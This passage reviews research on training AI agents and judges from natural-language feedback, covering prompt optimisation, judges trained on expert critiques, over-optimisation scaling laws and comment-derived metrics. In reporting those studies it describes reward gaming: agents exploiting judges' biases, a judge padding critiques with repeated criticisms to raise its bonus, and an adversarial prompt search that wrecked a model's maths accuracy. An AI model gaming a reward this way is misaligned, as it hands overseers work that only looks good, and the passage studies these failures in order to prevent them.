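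Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the feedback is wrong, by shuffling explanations between molecules. The average score on three proteins fell from 10.1 to 8.9 with a quarter of the explanations shuffled, to 9.3 with half and to 7.3 with all of them. They call this decline graceful. The rise between a quarter and a half suggests that luck also affects the scores a good deal. Shuffling produces only random errors, so the test doesn't cover consistent bias.

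In Feedback Descent, Lee and colleagues compared two prompts by finding the tasks on which only one succeeded. A model suggested what those tasks had in common, and they kept the suggestions that passed a statistical check. Feedback Descent and GEPA performed about equally well on the four GEPA tasks that weren't maths, although the paper's abstract claims that Feedback Descent outperforms GEPA. With Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 and GEPA 61.3. With GPT-4.1 mini, the averages were 66.6 and 67.0. Each method won two tasks with each model.

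### Where changing the weights works better

Finding one good molecule is also easier than learning a skill, because the feedback only has to improve that molecule. An agent's prompt has to help with tasks that nobody has commented on yet.

Song and colleagues tried Feedback Descent with Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored lower than both of their training methods on all nine tests. On Knights and Knaves it reached 5.5%, no better than the untrained model, while both training methods exceeded 80%. After learning from the DAPO maths problems, it gained 4 points on MATH500, less than a quarter of the gain from training. It came close to the two training methods only on stories, scoring 8.25 out of 10 on LitBench, well above GRPO.

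Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also tried GEPA-style prompt optimisation, as a baseline for their work on training judges. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert and supplied scores and written criticism. They first trained each agent directly on the expert's scores to measure how much it could improve. This added 39 points out of 100 to Qwen3-8B's short stories and 18 points to Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for alignment experiments. Prompt optimisation achieved none of this gain for Qwen3-8B and 25% of it, about 4 or 5 points, for Haiku.

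Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because GEPA's gains of 17 and 20 points came with Qwen3-8B, the same model that gained nothing in Ye and Benton's test. Haiku is a stronger model and did improve with better prompts, but it was tested on a different task, so we can't tell from these results whether stronger models make better use of a prompt.

The task seems to matter more. GEPA's largest gains were on tasks the model could already do but where the prompt hadn't specified what the system needed, such as a search for the missing article. A page of instructions can supply that. On the two maths tests, where the model has to reason better, GEPA gained only 3 to 5 points. Song and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. A paragraph can explain how to solve a Knights and Knaves puzzle, but a small model can still lose track halfway through, and training gives it practice.

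This explanation fits Ye and Benton's stories less well, since one would expect written advice to help a writer, as it helped Llama on LitBench. Perhaps Llama's first stories had faults that a few instructions could fix, while the expert in Ye and Benton's test demanded coherence and restraint that Qwen3-8B couldn't produce when asked. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models, prompts and judges.

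Ye and Benton's direct training also had a much larger budget, using around 100,000 scored attempts, while their prompt optimisation used somewhere between hundreds and thousands. But training Qwen3-8B against a judge that followed a written rubric achieved up to 35% of the possible gain with about 3,000 expert evaluations, so the small budget can't be the whole reason prompt optimisation achieved nothing.

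A developer who doesn't know which kind of task they have can try changing the prompt first. GEPA's main runs with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total across six tasks. If the score stops rising while the agent still makes mistakes despite clear instructions to avoid them, more instructions are unlikely to help, and training is probably worth the expense.

### Comments applied too widely

A prompt affects everything the agent does, including tasks the feedback didn't cover. Feedback Descent nearly doubled Llama's LitBench score, but on WritingBench, which isn't limited to stories, the score fell from 5.71 to 5.30. Advice about stories may have made the other writing worse. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts also lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 36.9 to 28.2 on IFBench, which tests constraints that didn't appear while GEPA was developing the prompt.

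Harmless-looking text in a prompt can make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that made GPT-5 Mini worse at maths without changing the task. Mixing facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions for formatting an answer cut its success on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model mostly copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving an answer. The search targeted the worst case, so ordinary notes should do much less harm, but a prompt full of irrelevant ones can still lower performance.

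*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how often a model applies a comment where it doesn't belong. The experiment used 100 comments that each suit only some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The researchers wrote half of the comments and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The model was Mistral-7B, which is now old.

Their remedy, C3PO, turns each comment into training data:

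1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request that the comment might concern, and writes requests to which it applies.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses. If the comment asks for code without explanation in answer to Python questions, a near miss might ask whether Python is more popular than another language.
3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
4. The model answers every request as usual, then revises its answers to the relevant ones to follow the comment.

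Training then minimises

L = L_prefer(relevant) + λ₁ L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ L_keep(near misses)

The first term falls as the model's revised answers become more likely relative to its original ones. The other two terms fall as the original answers become more likely, and the λs set the weights of those two terms.

In the table, the score for relevant requests has a maximum of 1, which means the model follows the comment much better than before. The score for other requests is the size of the change in either direction, so 0 is ideal. GPT-4 judged most of the answers.

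| Method | Relevant requests (higher is better) | Other requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training to imitate the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Training to prefer the revised answers, with no other requests | 0.33 | 0.52 |
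| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the comment in the prompt worked best where the comment was relevant, but it also changed many answers where it wasn't, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the comment only when it applied. Asking the model to think first about whether the comment applied halved the unwanted changes, but it also made the model follow relevant comments less often. With C3PO, the model followed relevant comments a little less than it did with the comment in the prompt, but most of the unwanted changes disappeared. A current model would probably be better at judging when a comment applies, so the problem may now be smaller than these results suggest.

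C3PO changes the weights, so developers who can't train the model can't use it. For those who can, it keeps comments from piling up in the prompt. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate small set of extra weights for each comment. When they added two sets together, the model followed both comments about as well as it had followed each one alone. They tested only ten pairs of comments, and an office might produce hundreds of comments.

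### Looking up comments when they apply

The alternative is to keep the comments outside the model and show it only the relevant ones. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* is the company's own case study of a chatbot product that does this when answering questions about a customer's documents. In its example, a user asks how to extract the week from a date, and the chatbot suggests a function that works in several databases but not in PostgreSQL, which the customer uses. An expert comments that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. The system stores the comment, retrieves it for later questions about databases and leaves it out when someone asks which software to use for a chart.

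The system also has to determine which of its parts should use a comment. When a user later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the PostgreSQL comment changes both the document search and the final answer. If it changed only the answer, the chatbot might have to write about PostgreSQL using documents about something else.

Databricks tested the product on questions about its own documentation. It defined a set of expert expectations in advance and turned them into short comments on the chatbot's answers. It doesn't say whether a person or a model worded the comments. Even 4 comments produced a clear improvement. With 32, the share of expectations that the chatbot met on new questions rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and how completely its answers covered the reference answers rose by 12 percentage points. Language models judged both measures.

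The larger gain is less surprising than it looks, because the comments told the chatbot the same expectations that the judge then checked. An expert with a few firm, general requirements could probably get a similar gain, but one whose complaints differ each time would need many more comments. Databricks also compares the chatbot with competing systems that received no comments, so the chatbot's lead doesn't show that it learns from comments better than they would. The case study doesn't report how often the chatbot applied a comment to the wrong question, the error that retrieval is supposed to prevent.

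## Judges trained on an expert's comments

An expert who can't read every attempt in a training run can still comment on a few thousand of them, and a language model can learn from those comments how to judge the rest. The comments affect the agent only through the judge's scores. This approach suits tasks such as fiction or research planning, where no program can check the result but an expert can usually tell good work from bad.

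### Over-optimisation

The judge only approximates the expert, so training rewards the agent for work the judge overrates as well as for good work. Suppose a judge of short stories scores ornate description slightly too highly. At first, both the judge's and the expert's scores rise as the agent's stories improve. Once the easy improvements run out, the agent can still raise its score by adding adjectives. The judge's scores keep rising while the expert's start to fall, and training past that point is called over-optimisation.

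*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. True reward rose roughly with √K and then declined, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from where it started.

More data from the expert postpones the decline, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that an agent trained on M comparisons between answers can improve by at most

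σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given task. If p is 1, the data allow a gain of at most 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 4.9σ with 100,000. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 27%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by a large reward model, fitted this pattern closely.

In that model, all the comparisons come before training. The usual remedy is to collect new feedback on what the agent does now, because a judge trained only on plain stories has not learned what the expert thinks of ornate ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small models, again using a reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never fully disappeared, and most methods gained little after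 the third round. Training the judge on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest round's data. An agent that had over-optimised early often failed to recover when training continued from that point.

### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton used this cycle with written comments. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. For each attempt it assessed, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100. The judge was the same model as the agent, to imitate a situation in which people know more than any model available to judge.

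The basic loop has four steps:

1. The agent makes new attempts, and the expert comments on a sample of them.
2. The researchers update the judge using those comments.
3. GRPO trains the agent on the judge's scores.
4. The expert scores some of the agent's latest attempts. If the scores have clearly fallen, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, training continues.

Ye and Benton measured success as the performance gap recovered:

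PGR = (s − s₀) / (s* − s₀)

Here s₀ is the expert's average score before training, s is the average after training with the judge, and s* is the average after training directly on the expert's own scores. For stories, the gap between s₀ and s* was 39 points, so a judge that recovered 35% of it improved the stories by about 14 points. For plans, the gap was 18 points, so recovering 35% of it was an improvement of about 6 points.

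The value of s* depends partly on when Ye and Benton stopped training, which they chose by hand. Training for longer on the expert's scores made the agent's outputs too alike. A different stopping point would have changed all the percentages.

| How the judge learned | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all; it used the expert's instructions | 8% (3 points) | 39% (7 points) |
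| From a rubric in its prompt | up to 35% (14 points), with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35% (6 points), with 30 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on fewer samples | about 80% (31 points), with up to 20 times fewer | 100% (18 points), with 10 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on more samples | 100% (39 points), with 3 times fewer | 100% (18 points) |

An expert sample is one attempt that the expert has assessed. The comparison is with training directly on the expert's scores. Even the untaught judge needed some expert samples, because the expert had to check whether training had gone too far every 50 to 100 steps.

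### Rubrics and fine-tuning

To write a rubric, the expert model read ten attempts alongside its own assessments and the judge's, looked for what the judge had missed or weighed wrongly, and wrote scoring instructions. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics for stories and 10 for plans, and used the three that best matched the expert's scores on several hundred other attempts. They used most of the roughly 3,000 expert samples for stories to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Both tasks need only scores, so the method used few of the expert's comments.

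Rubrics stopped helping after the first update. For plans, a judge with a rubric did no better than the untaught judge, perhaps because little in the rubric was new to Haiku. Putting complete examples of the expert's assessments into the judge's prompt mostly worked worse than a rubric, although using a separate set of examples for each story topic also recovered about 35%. Ye and Benton also tried asking for comments on the attempts that the judge scored least consistently, or on those where its assessment differed most from the expert's. Neither method was better than choosing attempts at random.

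Fine-tuning changes the judge's weights so that it learns to write the critique and score the expert would give. This takes many examples, and with too few, Qwen3-8B agreed with the expert less than it had before training. The smallest version for stories used 3,000 samples initially and another 1,500 every 500 training steps. That is far fewer than the roughly 100,000 used for training directly on the expert's scores, but it would still be a lot of work for a person.

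A further test showed why the later comments mattered. Ye and Benton used the judge from each round to train a new copy of Qwen3-8B from the beginning. The judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories by the untrained model, but after several hundred training steps, the later judges agreed with the expert more. The copies trained with the second- and third-round judges closed 100% of the gap. The copy trained with the first-round judge, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not.

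Could a developer predict which judges will hold up, without running the training? If GRPO only made each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, one small update would change the expert's average score by about

η × E[R × A]

where η is the size of the update, R is the expert's score for an attempt, A is the advantage that the judge's score gives it, and E is the average over attempts. The score should therefore rise as long as the judge and the expert tend to prefer the same attempts. In practice the estimate was too optimistic, and it mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suspect sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long stories. Agreement with the expert helped them to choose between similar judges, but it couldn't replace regular checks by the expert.

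### Comments against scores

Ye and Benton also tested whether the expert's words mattered or whether the scores would have been enough. They did this only for stories.

One judge was trained to predict the expert's scores without the comments. The agent over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert, but the agent over-optimised again and the agreement soon collapsed. With the same amount of expert data, the judge trained to write full critiques needed updating only every 800 steps and recovered the whole gap.

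Another judge learned from the expert's comments without scores. It read a story and the expert's critique, then wrote its own assessment and score. Ye and Benton removed the assessments that mentioned the critique and trained the judge to produce the rest from the story alone, which is self-distillation. The trained judge recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as a judge that also saw the expert's scores, and used about a seventh as much expert data as the judge trained on scores.

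This is strong evidence for training judges on comments, but the judges also differed in another way. The judge trained on scores produced a number straight away, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so some of its weakness may have come from not reasoning rather than from not seeing comments. A fairer test would compare two judges that both reason, only one of which learns from comments.

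### A model in the expert's place

No person gave feedback in these experiments. Claude's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points between readings, but its taste was otherwise probably more stable than a group of people's. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Results from runs with identical data could differ noticeably, though by less than the main differences between methods.

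Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Ye and Benton used as their alignment expert, may also have been poor at judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the first researcher on 77% of the 92 pairs. They found that Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on only 54%, with an error range of about 10 points either way, so it was not clearly better than guessing.

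Proposals differ from experiment plans, and newer models may do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's ratings of 72 research ideas correlated with human experts' ratings at 0.59 on average, while the experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. Ye and Benton were testing whether a weaker judge can learn a stronger one's opinions, which doesn't require those opinions to be right. But a developer who wants Haiku to write plans that researchers would admire can't assume that recovering 100% of Claude's gap will achieve this.

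Real experts would also disagree with one another. When the researchers in the *TASTE* study first rated proposals alone, their preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for the ratings they were strongly confident in. Several people's first impressions might therefore contain little consistent taste for a judge to learn.

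### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that reasons can also learn from people's choices alone. It reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the answer it considers better. Training rewards it if its choice matches a person's. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that this wastes any written reasons the person gave.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) showed how much this matters. A judge that picks between two answers at random is right half the time, but in maths a model rarely reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

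In one example, a judge compares two explanations of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and chooses the better-organised one. The human reviewer chose the same explanation, but did so because the other contained historical mistakes. Training on verdicts alone would fully reward the judge, even though it missed those mistakes.

The team used HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers with people's preferences and critiques, to measure how often judges reach the correct verdict but give a flawed critique. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised judge with 7 billion weights. These models are now old, but any judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck.

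### Human critiques as an answer key

To reward good critiques, a trainer needs a way to recognise them. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed, then tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. Each model tried both assessing each critique directly and comparing its main points with those in a person's critique of the same answers.

| Model | Accuracy without the human critique | Accuracy when comparing main points |
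|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The sample is tiny, but the difference is large for all three models. A person's comment turns a hard judgement into an easier comparison. The researchers chose GPT-5 mini for training because it was cheaper than Gemini.

Similarity is measured by the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the judge's points that the person also made, and R is the share of the person's points that the judge found. If the person made two main points and the judge makes both plus one other, P is 2/3 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.8. If the judge adds six others instead of one, P falls to 1/4 and F1 to 0.4. An early version used R alone, and the judge learned to list as many criticisms as possible.

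During training, the judge earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A right verdict with F1 above 0.5 also earns a bonus of up to 1, depending on the settings. Wrong verdicts earn no bonus because their critiques are nearly always flawed too. When the researchers dropped this rule, the judge became less accurate. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a stricter reward that multiplies the verdict's score by a score for the reasons, so a right verdict with bad reasons earns little or nothing.

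The bonus could itself be over-optimised. Late in long training runs, the judge raised its reward by repeating the same criticism many times, while its verdicts got worse. The researchers had to tell GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

### Extending the critiques to other data

Most collections of human preferences contain no critiques. The team's training data had 164,062 comparisons, but only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3, about 22%, used human critiques. Giving the bonus only on those comparisons made the judge worse than training it on verdicts alone for every comparison, probably because equally good critiques then received different rewards.

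Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for a critique without using a human one. They trained it on the comparisons that have human critiques and used it to supply the reward for the rest. The judge's critiques change during training, which makes a fixed MetaRM less accurate, so the researchers updated it at every step using the judge's latest critiques of the HelpSteer3 answers.

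They tested this by hiding half of the HelpSteer3 critiques. When one Qwen-based judge was rewarded only for its verdicts on the half without critiques, it averaged 53.5% over seven tests. Using a fixed MetaRM for that half raised the average to 54.9%, and using an updated one raised it to 55.5%. The updated version did about as well as training with all the human critiques, which suggests people could write half as many, at least when the remaining comparisons are of the same kind.

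### A small gain in accuracy, a larger one in use

In the main experiment, both judges reasoned before choosing, which makes it close to the fairer test that Ye and Benton's study lacked. With the same 7-billion-weight model and training data, rewarding critiques as well as verdicts improved accuracy on all seven tests, raising the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.) A judge with 32 billion weights averaged 73.0%, about 2.6 points more than the best earlier specialised judge built on the same model, though that judge had different training data.

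A gain of less than two points looks modest beside the collapse of Ye and Benton's judge trained on scores. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how a judge performs when a model optimises against it. Wang and colleagues also used the two smaller judges to choose among several programs written for the same task, in a test called HumanEval+:

| Programs to choose from | Judge trained on verdicts | Judge also trained on critiques |
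|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

Choosing from more programs gives a judge more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to pick one that only looks good. The judge trained on verdicts did slightly worse than no judge, and worse still when it had more programs to choose from. That resembles over-optimisation, although a drop of two points could be chance. The other judge benefited from the extra programs. The differences were much smaller on maths problems and general requests, at 1.6 and 0.3 points respectively with eight answers to choose from.

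The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with each judge. Four language models compared the results on a set of difficult requests. On average, they preferred the model trained with the critique-taught judge 52.3% of the time and the other model 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. The preferred model's answers were also shorter, so extra length doesn't explain the preference. People wrote the critiques used to teach the judge but didn't judge the final answers.

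All these experiments used single answers, not the long trajectories of a web agent. They also relied on a large set of careful critiques, which Wang and colleagues warn may not suit people with other preferences, such as those from a different culture. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need these critiques. It checks whether a judge's reasons are valid and support its verdict, then trains the judge to prefer the better-justified of several correct verdicts. This made the judges more accurate, including by up to 14.8 points on a stricter measure that counts a verdict only if it stays the same when the two answers swap places. This check can remove some lucky guesses at little expense, but it doesn't show which faults people care about most.

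## Metrics drawn from people's comments, compared with metrics designed by experts

The usual metrics for training an agent or a judge are the success rate and a list of behaviours drawn up by experts. Zhu and colleagues built AutoLibra to create metrics from people's comments instead. A comment is easier to write than a metric, and it may contain a complaint that no expert thought to list.

### What success rates and expert categories leave out

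In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to work with an agent on tasks they knew about or needed to do. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, planned trips, wrote the related-work sections of research papers or analysed tables of data. The person could send it messages or edit the shared document at any time.

By the simplest measure, whether the work was finished, the agent succeeded in all 150 attempts, partly because the people made sure the work got done. In the related-work task, they often had to direct the agent step by step. People preferred these results to those of an agent working alone in 66% to 86% of cases, depending on the task. But on a five-point scale where 3 meant neutral, their average satisfaction with the collaboration was 4.06 for data analysis, 3.78 for travel and 3.06 for related work.

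To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read every attempt and listed 26 types of error in five categories. Three of the researchers then labelled the errors in these attempts and in another 150 that involved simulated users. Failures of communication, such as not telling the user that a task was finished, occurred in 65% of the real attempts. Failures of situational awareness, such as repeating a question, occurred in 40%. The diagnosis is useful, but it took hundreds of careful readings, and a team with a different kind of agent would probably have to start again.

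Broad categories can also hide what needs fixing. In WebVoyager, a set of tasks for web agents, experts classified 44% of failures as "navigation stuck". That label would fit both our agent with the disabled Submit button and an agent that can't get past a login page, but an engineer would fix the two faults differently.

### From comments to metrics

AutoLibra imitates thematic analysis, in which social scientists label passages of text and group the labels into themes. It has five steps:

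1. GPT-4o splits each comment into separate points.
2. It finds the behaviour in the trajectory that each point refers to, and marks the point as positive or negative. The point, the behaviour and the sign together make up an "aspect".
3. Another model, o3-mini, groups similar aspects from all the comments into metrics. Each metric has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
4. o3-mini then acts as the judge. It rates every trajectory on every metric as good (+1), bad (−1) or not applicable.
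5. GPT-4o checks which aspects match one of the judge's ratings, with the same sign.

For example, one user in Collaborative Gym praised the agent for a consistent itinerary for a 20-day trip to the Maldives but complained that it froze in the last few minutes. This comment contains a positive aspect, about the agent's work on the itinerary, and a negative one, about the freeze. Another user praised an agent for writing and running a script quickly. Step 3 can put the freeze and the quick script in the same metric because both concern how promptly the agent responds. Zhu and colleagues first tried ordinary statistical clustering, but it mostly grouped comments by task instead of by behaviour.

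In the version of Collaborative Gym that Zhu and colleagues used, users commented on 197 attempts. For every other agent, five of the paper's authors wrote the comments, one per attempt, following instructions to name specific behaviours. Only the Collaborative Gym results can therefore show what users care about.

### Coverage and redundancy

Step 5 provides two measures of how well the metrics reflect the comments:

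coverage = aspects that match a rating / all aspects

redundancy = ratings that match no aspect / all ratings

Ratings of "not applicable" don't count. In the invented example below, three people comment on three laptop orders, and the judge uses three metrics. An asterisk marks each rating that matches something the person mentioned.

| What the person mentioned | Right product | Recovery from dead ends | Finding the way |
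|---|---|---|---|
| + chose the right laptop; − kept clicking a dead button | +1* | −1* | +1 |
| + found the form quickly; − didn't confirm the order | +1 | not applicable | +1* |
| − ordered the wrong laptop | −1* | +1 | +1 |

Four of the five things the people mentioned match a rating, so coverage is 80%. Four of the judge's eight ratings match nothing they mentioned, so redundancy is 50%. If we add a fourth metric, "keeping the user informed", and the judge rates all three orders on it, coverage rises to 100%, because the complaint about the missing confirmation now matches a rating. But redundancy also rises, to 55%, because six of the 11 ratings match nothing.

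AutoLibra prioritizes coverage. It generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keeps the sets whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, and picks the least redundant one. It then repeats the search with similar numbers of metrics until the results stabilize.

Redundancy is hard to interpret because unmatched ratings could still be correct and useful. A comment contains one or two aspects on average, while the judge may rate the same trajectory on half a dozen metrics, so many ratings are bound to have no match. In one experiment with a puzzle game, redundancy stayed between 47% and 59%. High coverage can also be misleading, since a vague metric such as "did the task well" would match almost any comment. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by telling o3-mini to group only very similar behaviours.

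The best sets of metrics covered about 88% of aspects on two collections of web tasks, WebArena and WebVoyager. Coverage was only 60% on Sotopia, where agents act out social situations such as negotiations, probably because the situations vary so much. Coverage fell by less than five points on comments that AutoLibra had not used to create the metrics, so about 80 comments were enough to anticipate most of what the same group of people would say about other attempts at web tasks. Removing the examples from each metric reduced coverage on Collaborative Gym by up to 30%.

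People also checked 40 samples of the models' work for each step and type of agent. They marked 95% of the aspects, 92% of the judge's ratings and 90% of the matches as completely correct. The lowest figure was 83%, for matches on WebVoyager. These figures may be slightly too high, because people can accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have reached independently. Nobody checked the clustering directly, because that would have required sorting more than 400 aspects by hand.

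### What AutoLibra found and missed

For WebVoyager, Zhu and colleagues matched their metrics to the experts' reasons for failure as follows:

| Metrics from comments | Experts' categories |
|---|---|
| Error recovery (15%), wasted steps (13%), navigation accuracy (11%), access barriers (2%) | Navigation stuck (44%) |
| Accuracy of information (16%) | Hallucination (22%) |
| Relevance of results (9%) | Prompt misalignment (9%) |
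| Quality of the final output (18%), search strategy (7%) | no equivalent |
| no equivalent | Visual grounding (25%) |

The percentages on the left show how often the judge gave a bad rating. Those on the right add up to 100, so they seem to be shares of all failures, and the two columns aren't directly comparable. Comparing the names is more informative, because an engineer can learn more from "wasted steps" and "access barriers" than from "navigation stuck".

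AutoLibra missed visual grounding errors, in which the agent misreads what is on the screen. Zhu and colleagues say this is because it uses only the agent's behaviour and has no access to the model's internals. Another, simpler explanation is that the people who commented read the trajectories as text, without screenshots, so they could hardly have noticed when the agent misread an image.

Experts had defined seven dimensions for Sotopia. AutoLibra recovered one of them, goal completion, and divided another, believability, into three more specific metrics. It also added metrics that the experts had not listed, including one for negotiation tactics. It found no separate metric for relationships, knowledge, secrets, financial benefits or social rules. Zhu and colleagues argue that goal completion and believability often capture knowledge, secrets and money. They say that problems with relationships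 and social rules are rare, but concede that AutoLibra doesn't capture them.

Metrics drawn from people's comments can miss rare faults, which is a serious weakness if those faults matter. If an agent breaks an important social rule once in a thousand conversations, a sample of 100 may contain no comment about it. Even if someone does notice, AutoLibra tends to drop the resulting metric, because the judge applies it to every conversation while people rarely mention it, and this adds to redundancy. Experts can include a metric for such a rule before any agent has broken it.

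For Collaborative Gym, Zhu and colleagues matched nine metrics to the five expert categories and found roughly similar failure rates. Some of the matches are loose. One pairs "responsiveness and efficiency", on which the judge marked down 75% of attempts, with the experts' "communication" category, which had a 65% failure rate, but waiting for a slow agent is different from not being told what it is doing. It might be fairer to say that users often complained about slowness, which none of the five category names mentions.

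### Using the metrics to improve agents

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the metrics could guide improvements. In Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game, the player changes the rules by pushing blocks with words on them. For example, lining up "key", "is" and "win" means that touching the key wins the game. Two of the authors acted as prompt engineers. In each round they collected 18 attempts by GPT-4o, three at each of six puzzles, and commented on them. AutoLibra turned the comments into metrics, and the engineers edited the prompt to raise the agent's scores on those metrics.

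The second experiment, on WebVoyager, changed the weights of a small Llama model. People again commented on 18 attempts per round. The judge then scored a larger set of attempts on the resulting metrics, and the researchers trained the model on the top 10%.

| Round | Baba-Is-AI: success | Baba-Is-AI: average on metrics | WebVoyager: success | WebVoyager: average on metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
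| Start | 33.3% | 15.8% | 34.8% | 45.9% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 28.2% | 35.5% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 52.7% | 56.7% | 39.7% | 69.9% |

The paper gives three different baselines for Baba-Is-AI. The main text reports a rise from 25% to 55%, while the appendix reports 30% to 55% on all 40 puzzles and 33% to 53% on the 34 that the engineers had not worked on. The table matches the last pair of figures, so the gain on new puzzles was probably about 20 points. The gain was similar when Claude 3.5 Sonnet played instead of GPT-4o.

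The game experiment can't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the metrics are better targets for prompt engineering than the success rate, because no engineers worked from the success rate alone. It is also unclear whether the engineers ignored the success rate. The text says they did, but in the published pseudocode they revise the prompt until the game score goes up.

The engineers also contributed a lot of their own knowledge. They wrote worked examples and a strategy guide, and in the last round they gave the agent the coordinates of every object instead of relative directions. Someone who had only watched the agent play might have done the same. But the metrics helped show where each edit had worked. After the engineers explained how to identify the winning rule, the agent's score for identifying it rose from 35% to 55%, and later to 87.5%. Its score for building a new winning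 rule never rose above about 5%.

Similar edits raised success in MiniHack, a harder game, from 0% to 25%, compared with 10% for an ordinary prompt. Some of the advice was too specific. For example, the engineers told the agent that the exit was always in the east, which was true of the puzzles they had studied but not of some others.

The WebVoyager experiment did compare comment-based metrics with a judge's opinion of whether the agent had achieved its goal. Choosing attempts by the judge's opinion brought no significant improvement, though the paper gives no figures. The starting model had already trained on attempts chosen this way, so it may have had little left to learn from more of them. The judge's opinion was also not a reliable outcome reward. The experiment therefore suggests that comment-based metrics can add something to such a judge, but it doesn't show that they beat true success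 rates.

The average score on the metrics rose by 24 points on WebVoyager, but the success rate rose by only 5. Some metrics may describe things people like that don't determine whether a task succeeds, such as taking fewer steps. Or the model may have partly learned what the judge rewards, since the same metrics were used to choose its training data and measure its progress.

### Rubrics from experts, models and reference answers

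Comments aren't the only cheap source of metrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote a separate rubric for every training question, with between 7 and 20 criteria. For a question about a patient with too much acid in the blood, one criterion was that the answer recommend a safe dose for the first four hours. The reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria had a weight of 1 and important ones 0.7. An answer that meets two essential criteria but misses two important ones earns 2 / 3.4, or about 0.59. In another version, which worked slightly better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score.

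Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a model that had not seen a reference answer | 32.0% |
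| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a model that had seen a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics were no better than the best model-written ones, and they cost far more to produce. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Some expertise was still necessary, because the model wrote clearly worse rubrics without a reference answer.

GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and the final test, which probably favours the methods that used rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test that needed no rubric, their relative advantage over plain judge scores was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

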